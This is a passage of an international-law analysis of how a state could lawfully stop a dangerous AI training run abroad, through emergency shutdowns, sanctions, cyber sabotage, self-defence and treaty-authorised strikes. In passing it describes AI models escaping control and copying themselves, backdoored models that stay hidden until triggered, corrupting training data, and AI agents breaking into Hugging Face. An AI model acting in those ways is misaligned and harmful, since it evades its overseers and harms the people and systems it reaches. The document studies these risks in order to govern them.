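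California's government published a more modest plan on 16 November. State officials could halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its system. The plan is a sensible way to deal with weak evidence, because officials could act within hours but would then have to defend their decision before a judge.

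None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress the month before, but the form of their AI legislation was still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House had shown little interest in compulsion. Trump's executive order of 29 September imposes no obligations on private parties, as *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) pointed out. His Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, adopted its charter in October and warned companies against reporting incidents late. It also commissioned a report on AI risk, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

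### Sanctions and chip export controls

State A cannot give orders in State B, but it can refuse to do business there. International lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. It is lawful even if State B has done nothing wrong, because states have no general duty to trade with one another. State A can stop selling chips to the company, bar it from State A's cloud services, freeze its bank accounts in State A and expel State B's diplomats.

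Treaties can remove some of this freedom. In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ found that the American trade embargo violated a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries, although it did not regard the embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. Members of the World Trade Organization have also promised not to ban most exports to one another. They may impose such bans to protect their essential security interests, but a panel held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that a government's own claim to be doing so is not always enough. Freezing the reserves of State B's central bank would be riskier than freezing the company's account, because international law gives state property special protection.

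Chip controls are attractive because few firms make the chips, and the United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. But developers get around the controls, and governments relax them. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, enough for dozens of sites like the one in the example, though none had been shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, and the department did not issue a rule on this until 16 November. Lau and colleagues report that a week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that allegedly helped supply China with restricted chips.

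Export controls come too late to stop a site that already has its chips. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in the chips or their memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have about 250 such faults in 100 days. Even if every fault ruined a chip and State A blocked all replacements, the company would still have more than 97 per cent of its chips after 100 days. Financial sanctions might work faster if the company depends on foreign investors or lenders to pay for its electricity.

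### Countermeasures

Suppose State A wants to go further and break one of its own promises to State B, for instance by suspending an aviation agreement. It could justify this as a countermeasure if State B had broken the law first. The Articles on State Responsibility set these conditions:

- State B has committed an internationally wrongful act against State A.
- State A has called on State B to comply, announced what it will do and offered to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
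- The measure is directed at State B and meant to make it comply, not to punish it.
- The measure is in proportion to the injury, and State A can reverse its effects as far as possible.
- State A uses no force and violates no fundamental human rights.
- State A stops as soon as State B complies.

A 1978 dispute between France and the United States shows how the rule is ordinarily used. France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded with an order barring some Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal found that the response was not clearly disproportionate and that the United States had been entitled to make it.

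In the example case, State A cannot meet the first condition, because the training run is neither State B's act nor unlawful. State A could point to State B's duty of due diligence, but it would have to prove that State B had neglected it.

State A would also act at its own risk. If a tribunal later found that State B had done nothing wrong, State A's countermeasure would be an ordinary breach, so State A would owe reparation and State B could take countermeasures in return. A treaty requiring State B to prevent such runs would put State A in a much stronger position.

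### The plea of necessity

A state can plead necessity even if State B has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25, a state may be excused for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the state cannot rely on the plea if it contributed to the emergency. The plea cannot excuse armed force against another state, because Article 26 excludes breaches of the most fundamental rules of international law.

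The bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is a questionable precedent for bombing a data centre. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, with nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil. Salvage crews failed to refloat the ship, detergent failed to contain the oil, and the hull began to break up. Ten days after the grounding, British aircraft started bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no formal legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said that everything else had failed. No government protested.

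The International Law Commission used the Torrey Canyon incident to illustrate necessity. But the British bombed an abandoned wreck on the high seas, with nobody on board, when oil from it was already reaching British beaches. A data centre in State B is on another state's territory and has people inside, and the harm to State A is only predicted.

The ICJ considered a forecast of harm in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing for Budapest's drinking water and the river's plants and animals, and later pleaded necessity. The Court agreed that a country's natural environment can be an essential interest, but it rejected the plea because the dangers were too uncertain, Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, and Hungary had helped to bring about the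 situation. The Court conceded that a distant peril can count as imminent if its arrival is already "certain and inevitable".

State A could not show this about the company's model. The Commission's commentary allows for some scientific uncertainty, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. But experts disagree about whether any model will escape human control, and State A does not know what this one can do. If State A has frontier developers of its own, State B would also argue that State A had helped to create the danger. Even if the plea succeeded, State A might have to pay for the damage, because the Articles leave open the question of compensation.

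### Cyber sabotage

A government may instead prefer to damage the project secretly through its computers. Under the most widely accepted test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. The *Tallinn Manual*, which international experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, lists factors for judging this, including how severe the harm is, how directly it follows and whether the operation has a military character. Malicious code that blows up a power station would be a use of force, while code that takes a website down for an afternoon normally would not. Governments disagree about cases in between. France, for example, does not rule out treating an operation that causes no physical damage as a use of force.

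Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of a cyberattack causing physical damage. It made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz fail while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists and researchers widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted it. Iran's stock of enriched uranium continued to grow in 2010, and the worm spread to tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with the plant.

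The first edition of the *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, because it destroyed equipment, and that some also considered it an armed attack. No state has publicly taken either position, not even Iran, which had the most obvious reason to. Lawyers therefore have a strong analogy to a bombing but almost no state practice to support it.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, consider operations that would corrupt the data on which Chinese developers train their models. They think such operations are unlikely to be a use of force, and they know of no rule that makes cyber sabotage or espionage unlawful in itself. They add that China's AI development is very unlikely to amount to an armed attack or an imminent one, so the United States could not claim self-defence against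 it. The development is also not usually a prohibited intervention, which rules out most countermeasures. Their case for sabotage therefore depends on its being lawful in itself.

An operation that only spoils files or delays a run is probably not a use of force. If it permanently ruined thousands of chips, it would look much more like Stuxnet, and if it started a fire that killed the night shift workers, hardly anyone would deny that it was force. State A might not be able to guarantee which of these outcomes its operation would have.

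Sovereignty is a harder obstacle. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) sorts governments' views into three groups. France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful. Most Western governments look for physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government work, and lawyers could dispute whether a secretly corrupted model has lost a function. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself. Corn and Jensen's conclusion is therefore compatible with the United Kingdom's position and perhaps with that of the United States, but France and the African Union would consider the intrusion alone a violation.

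Kurosaki expects the law to move towards the French and African view, because countries that invest in AI want legal protection for it, though he acknowledges that a majority of states cannot make customary law by voting. He is more convincing about the disadvantage of the permissive view. A state that says entering a foreign laboratory's computers breaks no rule will find it hard to complain when another state does the same to its laboratories.

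A state also may not coerce another on matters the other is free to decide for itself, and State B's AI policy is one of them. Corn and Jensen accept that sabotage could violate this rule if it was meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected prerogative. Kurosaki doubts that secretly corrupting training data is coercive, since the victims do not know about it and nobody is pressing them to change their policy. That reasoning fits an operation meant to gain a commercial lead, but State A wants to prevent something State B has decided to allow. If depriving a government of control over its own choices is enough for coercion, as Britain's attorney general suggested in 2022, that purpose would count heavily against State A.

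Sabotage could also defeat its own aim. Kurosaki points to research in which models with hidden malicious behaviour acted normally until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A government that secretly made a model less predictable could increase the risk of losing control that it wanted to prevent. If it only destroyed the current run, the company could start again from a stored copy.

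### State A's options against the company

In the example case, State A can lawfully refuse to sell the company more chips, cut it off from State A's banks and cloud services, and keep the finished model out of its own market, subject to its trade treaties. None of this is likely to stop a run that needs 58 days and already has its hardware. State A cannot take countermeasures because State B has broken no obligation, and it cannot plead necessity because it cannot clearly establish the peril. A cyber operation that wiped the run without damaging the chips would probably not be a use of force, but many governments would call it a violation of State B's sovereignty. If the company had a copy, the operation would delay the run by weeks at most. State A's best chance is to persuade State B to act, since State B can inspect the site, pass an emergency law and send its own police, and can switch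 the power back on if State A was wrong.

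## When a state may use armed force against a project abroad

Suppose State B's government has read State A's notice and declined to act, and the company's run continues. If State A wants to bomb the site, it needs one of three legal grounds: State B's consent, a Security Council decision or self-defence. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lists the same three and leaves aside the disputed question of whether states may also intervene in a humanitarian emergency. State A needs one of these grounds even to issue an ultimatum, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful.

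In March 2026 Iran struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, which cites The Guardian, this was perhaps the first documented case of a state deliberately attacking commercial data centres. Iran wanted to weaken its enemies' military and intelligence work, not to stop an AI project. But the strikes were still a use of force against the Emirates and Bahrain because they hit those states' territory, regardless of who owned the servers.

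### Consent of the territorial state

If State B invites State A's forces in, their operation is not a use of force against State B. In January 2013, for example, French troops entered Mali at the request of its interim president to stop an advance by armed groups. The Articles on State Responsibility require the consent to be valid and the operation to stay within the limits of that consent, so permission for State A's inspectors to visit the site would not cover an air raid. The company cannot consent on State B's behalf, and consent that State A obtained by threatening an attack would be invalid.

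State B can also withdraw its consent. Congo's government had allowed Ugandan troops to fight rebels near the border, but the ICJ held in 2005 that Congo had withdrawn any consent by 8 August 1998. Uganda's operations after that date needed another justification, and the Court found none. State B also cannot give State A powers that State B does not have. If State B's police may not shoot an engineer to stop a training run, State A's commandos may not either.

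Consent would be most useful in the example case if State B wanted to close the site but couldn't, perhaps because a militia was guarding it. A government that controls its territory can cut the site's power itself. States could also consent years ahead in a treaty, but that raises other problems.

### Authorisation by the Security Council

The Security Council could authorise an attack on the site even if nobody was planning an attack on State A. Article 39 requires only a threat to the peace, and the Council has wide discretion over what counts as one. In September 2014 it decided that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat, although no government had intended the epidemic. It could apply the same reasoning to a model that might escape its developers' control.

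In *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, Deeks (2015) treats the UN Security Council's power to authorise preventive force as uncontroversial. She quotes a panel that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004. The panel rejected preventive strikes by single states, but said that a state with good arguments and good evidence for preventive action should put them to the Council.

State A would need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto. An abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution. The Council authorised force in Libya in 2011 with China and Russia abstaining. State A would therefore only have to persuade permanent members friendly to State B to abstain. If State B were itself a permanent member, it could veto the resolution. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on the use of force.

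The Council would probably begin by ordering State B to stop. In July 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment in itself, and in December it imposed sanctions. It could similarly order State B to halt training runs above a certain size.

Such an order would not allow State A to enforce it by bombing. The Council never authorised force to carry out its demands on Iran. When it does authorise force, it usually permits states to use "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". The United States and Britain argued in 2003 that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived an authorisation from 1990, but most international lawyers disagreed. If a veto blocked State A in the Council, it could turn to the General Assembly, which can recommend collective measures. But few lawyers think the Assembly can make an attack lawful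 if the Charter would otherwise forbid it.

### Self-defence and the *Caroline* formula

State A can invoke self-defence without anyone's permission, so it is most likely to claim this ground if the Council is deadlocked. Article 51 permits force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack. The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) finds four levels of seriousness in the *Nicaragua* judgment, of which armed attack is the highest, above a violation of sovereignty, unlawful interference and a use of force.

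The article, an opinion piece, puts espionage and data theft well below an armed attack. By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have entitled any state to fire a missile. The article does count a cyber operation as an armed attack if it opens a dam above a town or shuts down an electricity grid in winter. It also counts Stuxnet as an armed attack, though no government has called it one.

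The usual test for using force before an attack comes from the *Caroline* dispute. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada, killing at least one American. In the correspondence that followed, the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain's actions also had to be reasonable and not excessive. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this test and claimed that Britain had met it.

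The Nuremberg tribunal relied on the formula when it rejected Germany's claim to have invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. But Webster wrote when international law did not generally prohibit war, so lawyers still dispute how much of his rule survived the Charter. State A could hardly satisfy the rule anyway, because a 58-day training run leaves plenty of time for deliberation and State A still has other means to try.

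### Four readings of Article 51

Lawyers often use "pre-emptive" for force against an attack that is about to happen and "preventive" for force against a danger that may arise later, though usage varies and Deeks reserves "pre-emptive" for cases in between. Lawyers disagree about how close an attack must be before the threatened state may strike.

On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may use force in self-defence only after an armed attack has begun. Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup, three influential international lawyers of the twentieth century, held this view. Mary Ellen O'Connell defends it in *Self-Defence, Pernicious Doctrines, Peremptory Norms* (2019), her contribution to a book with Christian Tams and Dire Tladi. She starts from the words "if an armed attack occurs" and argues that lawyers should read Article 51 narrowly because it is an exception to a general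 ban on force.

The drafting history supports O'Connell. Early drafts of the Charter did not mention self-defence. Latin American states asked for a provision because they feared that the ban on force would prevent them from defending one another before the Security Council had acted. The American delegation, which wrote the text, considered allowing force in anticipation of an attack but rejected the idea. O'Connell cites one of its members, Harold Stassen, who said that the delegates did not want any state to invoke self-defence before it was actually attacked.

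Deeks considers this a minority view today, but it has more support among governments than her list of scholars suggests. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly opposed rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51. Even Brownlie allowed an exception for a fleet that approaches a coast after its government has announced an attack.

A more common reading in Western countries permits force against an imminent attack. Its supporters point out that Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right, which they take to mean the right that existed before 1945, including the *Caroline* rule. Britain, Israel and the United States have invoked this reading, and the UN panel of 2004 accepted it. Many scholars cite as an example Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli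 shipping. Israel drew little criticism from UN members, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack.

Some governments and lawyers think that even this rule makes a state wait too long. The American lawyer Michael Schmitt would let a state act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively, if the adversary both intends to attack and is able to. Deeks gives the example of a state with concrete intelligence that another government is about to hand nuclear weapons to terrorists. On this reading, the state could bomb the storage site, but a general worry that this might happen someday would not be enough.

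The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed in 2012 that governments judge imminence by several factors, including the probability and scale of the attack and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Britain and Australia endorsed his approach in 2017. Britain still requires the attack to be imminent, however. Its attorney general told Parliament in 2004 that the law does not allow a strike against a more remote threat.

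The broadest reading permits preventive force even when nobody knows when or where an attack might come. The American *National Security Strategy* of 2002 left open the use of force "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Many lawyers took this as claiming a right to use preventive force, though others read it as a version of the last-window rule. Some scholars accept preventive strikes because they think the Charter's rules on force are no longer binding. Few governments openly agree with them.

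### Whether training a model can be an armed attack

All four readings require an armed attack that has happened, is about to happen or is at least a real prospect. State A therefore has to argue that the training run is an armed attack or will lead to one, even though nobody at the company wants to hurt anyone.

State A could start by arguing that the effects of an escaped AI model could make it an armed attack, even if its developers meant well. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), the *Nicaragua* judgment means that an armed attack depends on scale and effects, whatever the attacker's intentions. An escaped model that shut down hospitals and water supplies might kill as many people as an invasion.

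State A would then argue that it cannot wait for the damage to begin, because once training ends, a strike on the site might miss copies of the model elsewhere, including any it had made itself. If the model could kill everyone, waiting could also leave nobody to defend. State A could cite the British lawyer Christopher Greenwood, who accepts that an attack with weapons of mass destruction may count as imminent earlier than a conventional one, because the victim state could no longer protect its people once the attacker had launched it. On this argument, State A's last window of opportunity would close when training ends.

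The argument relies on a weak reading of the cases, though it is serious and anyone certain that the finished model would kill everybody will find it hard to resist. The ICJ has not treated intention as irrelevant. In *Nicaragua* it said it knew too little about the circumstances and possible motives of some border incursions to decide easily whether they were armed attacks. In *Oil Platforms* it noted that nobody had proved that the mine that hit one ship had been laid to harm that ship or other American vessels.

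States have also treated dangerous accidents differently from attacks. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada billed the Soviet Union for part of the clean-up and eventually received 3 million Canadian dollars. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, fallout spread across Europe, but no government claimed a right to use force in self-defence. A training run that has harmed nobody gives a state a weaker case for using force than either accident did.

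The seriousness of a possible attack also does not make it imminent. Greenwood wants evidence that the adversary has the weapons and intends to use them. The company may have neither a dangerous model nor any wish to attack. State A has only a forecast, which other experts dispute, that an unfinished system might one day act in ways nobody intended. Deeks quotes Matthew Waxman, an American lawyer, who argues that waiting for a specific attack pushes states to try peaceful means and makes mistakes less likely, because the adversary's intentions become clearer. That benefit is smaller for AI, because a few more days of satellite pictures may reveal a missile crew's preparations but will not show what a model has learned.

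The argument would also permit far too many wars. Suppose a state could use force whenever the possible deaths, multiplied by their probability, were high enough. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people would equal 82 million expected deaths. At one chance in 10,000, the figure would still be 820,000, more than most wars have killed. State A would choose the probability itself, so it could justify attacking almost any frontier laboratory.

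Other states could use the same reasoning against State A if it had frontier developers of its own. China and the United States could each claim a right to bomb the other's data centres, and each would then have a reason to strike first. Nuclear arsenals also carry some risk of an irreversible catastrophe, but in *Nicaragua* the ICJ held that no general rule limits a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted one. If possessing nuclear missiles is not an armed attack, it is hard to see how training a commercial model could be one.

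In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ did not say that a threat to a state's survival creates a right of self-defence without an attack, though State A's lawyers might cite the opinion. The judges split evenly, and the court concluded on its president's casting vote that it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival. That passage concerns the weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself.

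Self-defence also requires that peaceful means would not work. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can limit frontier AI development in ways that outsiders and independent auditors can verify. If they are right, State A could offer an agreement to stop both countries' projects, and it would struggle to call an air raid necessary if it had never done so.

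Some lawyers who want to keep the rule strict accept that a government might break it in an extreme case and ask for forgiveness afterwards. A government convinced that its whole population would die might well do so. Other states could consider its reasons in deciding how to respond. But the attack would still be unlawful, so a later government with a less reliable forecast could not cite it to claim a legal right to attack.

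### If an AI system is already attacking

The legal position changes once a system is doing harm. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the citizenship law blog Future of Citizenship, is about what international law says on using force to stop rogue AI. If "rogue" means that a model is already crashing State A's power grid and killing hospital patients, the scale and effects may well be those of an armed attack, and State A would be responding to actual rather than predicted harm.

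Lawyers would still disagree about whether harm that no person intended can be an armed attack, because there is no precedent. State A would also have to show that destroying the site would help and that no milder measure would. State B could probably switch off a model running in one building faster than State A could plan a raid, and if copies were running in ten countries, destroying one building might achieve little. The case for force is therefore strongest when the attack is under way, State A knows which machines are carrying it out, and State B will not or cannot shut them down.

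If State B's own armed forces had trained the model and were preparing to use it against State A's air defences, the legal problem would be familiar because State A would face an identifiable attacker with a plan. Many Western lawyers would accept a strike just before the operation began. State A would need evidence of the planned attack, not merely of the model's abilities.

### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

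The example project belongs to a company, so State A also needs a reason to use force in State B, which has attacked nobody. Governments that bomb armed groups abroad often say that the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the groups. Terranova defines this doctrine as applying when a private group has carried out an armed attack from another state's territory and that state does not deal with the threat. The victim state may then use force there without the host's consent.

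The *Caroline* incident fits this pattern, since Britain attacked a private ship in a country with which it was at peace. Deeks traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, under which a neutral country must stop warring parties from using its territory. More recent examples include South Africa's letter to the Council in 1980 about raids into Zambia and Turkey's defence of its operations in northern Iraq in 1996. The United States relied on the doctrine for the 2011 raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden. Turkey, Australia, Canada and the United States invoked it for their strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria.

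The doctrine's legal standing is disputed. O'Connell argues that a state may use military force against a private group abroad only with the host's express consent or the Council's authorisation. The ICJ has not accepted the doctrine either. In 2004 it described self-defence as a right against an armed attack "by one State against another State", and in 2005 it declined to decide whether states may defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Only a small minority of UN members openly support the doctrine, though they include several of the strongest military powers, and many other states have taken no public position.

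Even supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine could not easily apply it to the company, because they require an actual or imminent armed attack before they ask whether the host state is willing and able to respond. State B's refusal to inspect the site might breach its duty of due diligence, but it would not make a training run an armed attack.

Terranova considers cases in which private groups actually attack with AI. Lawyers judge whether a state is able to stop such groups partly by its resources and its past response to them. Few poor countries could stop an AI-enabled attack from their territory, so powerful states could call them "unable" almost automatically. She would therefore drop "unable" from the test for such attacks and allow force only when the host state is unwilling to act. This would protect a government that cooperates but lacks engineers, but the victim state might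 have to endure continuing attacks while that government tried and failed to stop them. Technical help from the victim state would often be better than either rule.

### Why the plea of necessity cannot justify an attack

A government with no case for self-defence cannot rely on necessity instead, even though that plea requires only a grave and imminent peril, not an armed attack. Under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, none of the general excuses, including necessity, covers a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. Examples are the bans on genocide and slavery and, in most lawyers' view, the ban on aggressive force.

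A state cannot plead necessity to excuse breaching a peremptory norm. The plea depends on the interest the state protected outweighing the rule it broke, and a peremptory norm does not allow that comparison. As O'Connell puts it, no superior law exists that could justify the breach. Allowing the plea would also make Article 51 meaningless, because any state that could not show an armed attack would call its operation necessary instead.

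Self-defence and consent do not have this problem, although the same chapter of the Articles mentions both. They help define what the rule prohibits. The Charter forbids force unless an exception applies, so a state that defends itself lawfully has not broken the rule and needs no excuse.

Necessity might still excuse a small use of force. The International Law Commission's usual example of a peremptory norm is the prohibition of aggression, and some lawyers think that a small use of force might violate the Charter without being aggression. Belgium pleaded necessity in 1999, when Yugoslavia sued it at the ICJ over NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war, but the Court found in 2004 that it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on the plea. State A would gain little from this uncertainty, because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory, and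 State A still could not clearly establish the grave and imminent peril that the plea requires.

### Legal claims for strikes on nuclear sites

State A might argue instead that governments have come to tacitly accept strikes on dangerous technology. Past strikes on nuclear sites are the closest thing to a precedent.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel claimed self-defence. It said that Iraq wanted the reactor for nuclear weapons and that the reactor would soon be operating, after which an attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was arguing that this was its last window of opportunity to act. State A's argument would be very similar, because it can bomb the site before the training finishes but may have nothing useful to bomb afterwards.

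No member of the Security Council accepted Israel's claim of self-defence. In Resolution 487 the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Britain's ambassador found no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, voted for the resolution, explaining that Israel had broken the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. Her explanation left open whether a similar attack might be lawful after diplomacy had failed.

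On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near al-Kibar in Syria, and almost nobody objected. The CIA later identified it as a nearly finished reactor, probably built with North Korean help to produce plutonium. As Deeks notes, Syria was still some way from having material for a bomb, so the attack did not meet the *Caroline* test. She suggests that states may have become more tolerant of force against weapons of mass destruction, but says one case cannot prove it.

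The silence has simpler explanations. Syria had few allies and had built the reactor in secret, while Iraq had let international inspectors visit Osirak. Syria denied having a reactor, so it could not easily complain that one had been destroyed. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018 and offered no legal justification at the time, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject.

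Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an imminent and existential threat and that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024. The United States claimed collective self-defence, the right to help a state that is under attack and asks for assistance.

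Governments were divided over the attacks on Iran. The G7, a group of seven large Western-aligned economies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. French President Emmanuel Macron said he shared the aim of keeping Iran from nuclear weapons but saw no legal basis for the American strikes. The BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and China, said the attacks violated international law. The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning or approving them.

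In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. Dawn reports that American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. President Trump said he wanted to eliminate imminent threats from Iran. Guterres condemned both countries' use of force and Iran's retaliation across the region. The campaign went far beyond nuclear sites, so it is poor evidence for a right to carry out a single limited strike.

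### Whether these reactions have changed the law

States can change customary law through a general practice that they accept as law. A treaty's meaning can also develop if the parties' later practice shows that they agree on its interpretation. The record of strikes on nuclear facilities meets neither condition. Only a handful of states have carried out or defended such strikes, and many others called those on Iran illegal.

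The attackers' own arguments are also evidence against a new rule. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ explained that a state confirms a rule when it appears to break it but defends itself by citing an exception. In 2025 Israel and the United States relied on an imminent threat, an existing conflict or the defence of an ally, and did not claim that they could bomb any programme that might become dangerous. Their critics found the facts unconvincing, but both sides argued within the usual legal categories.

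O'Connell would add that state practice can never loosen a peremptory norm, and that the law of self-defence can only become more restrictive. Her co-author Tams thinks state practice can change how lawyers interpret the Charter. His view better reflects how governments treat the law, but such a change would still require broad agreement, which does not exist here.

The political response to such attacks has changed. The United States, Israel's closest ally, voted to condemn Israel's strike in 1981 but joined the bombing in 2025. A government that attacked a widely feared project might now expect less isolation than Israel faced in 1981, especially if it published good evidence. Deeks expects other states to demand such evidence, and the CIA's disclosures about Syria may help to explain why other states stayed silent about the strike there.

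State A could not expect the same leniency in the example case. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors found uranium particles in the ruins at al-Kibar. State B has made no promise about AI training, and there is no accepted test that would show, before or after the bombing, whether the model was dangerous. State A also has no missile attacks to cite.

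## Whether a treaty could authorise force in advance

A treaty could fill the gap in State A's case. State B would promise to prevent large training runs, and might also agree in advance that other states could attack a project that violated the treaty. The most explicit proposal of this kind is MIRI's draft treaty. Article XII would permit "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against anyone who tries to develop superintelligence.

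The commentary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the draft as an illustration, and the drafters admit they are "not well-versed in international law". They made the part about force explicit, though similar treaties often leave it unstated, because they think that a threat deters better if every government knows about it beforehand and that written limits make abuse less likely.

### What Article XII would permit

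Any party could act without the approval of the treaty's executive council if it had "credible evidence" that a state or another actor was working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently" intended to. Imminence here refers to the start of the forbidden work rather than to an attack, as it does in the law of self-defence. State A could therefore strike before State B's company had switched on its chips, which is earlier than most readings of Article 51 of the UN Charter allow.

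Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a party must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The appeal does not have to succeed. The exception could also apply so often that the requirement has little effect, because 10,000 chips would pass the draft's training limit in under three days and no sanction works that fast.

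The article lists cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, military action to destroy AI hardware, and the disabling of particular facilities. It does not mention arresting or killing researchers, but it introduces the list with "may include", so it does not clearly rule out either.

Article XII requires parties to keep harm to civilians and essential services low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, since it forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm even if the mission fails without that attack. The treaty could not lower that standard, because the Geneva Conventions and customary law would still apply, but a commander who read only Article XII might think it had. The drafters could solve this by adding a sentence requiring every action to comply with the law of armed conflict.

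Under the article, a party may act only to prevent superintelligence. It may not use the action as a pretext for regime change, for taking territory or resources, or for wider military aims, and the article prohibits annexation and permanent occupation. But if State B's rulers vowed to rebuild the site after every strike, State A could argue that removing them was the only way to stop the project, and that its action was therefore not a pretext for regime change. The article also appears to allow temporary occupation, and it sets no time limit.

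At the start of the action, or "as soon as security permits", the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It does not have to publish its evidence, which is what other governments would most want to see. State A could keep an act of sabotage secret by claiming that security never permitted a statement.

The attacker must stop if the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended, if the chips or other key assets are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or if the attacker itself decides that the threat has abated. These conditions are clearer than the aims of most military campaigns, but they rely heavily on hardware. If the engineers had already copied the model to another country, a literal reading of the article would require State A to stop once it had verifiably destroyed the chips, even though the model still existed.

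The other parties promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action that meets the article's requirements does not justify the use of force in response. If State B had signed, it would have given up the right to shoot down the aircraft on their way to the data centre. Its air defence officers would have a few minutes to decide whether the aircraft were attacking only the chips or starting a war. In practice few governments would keep such a promise, and a state that attacked expecting State B to keep it would be taking a large risk.

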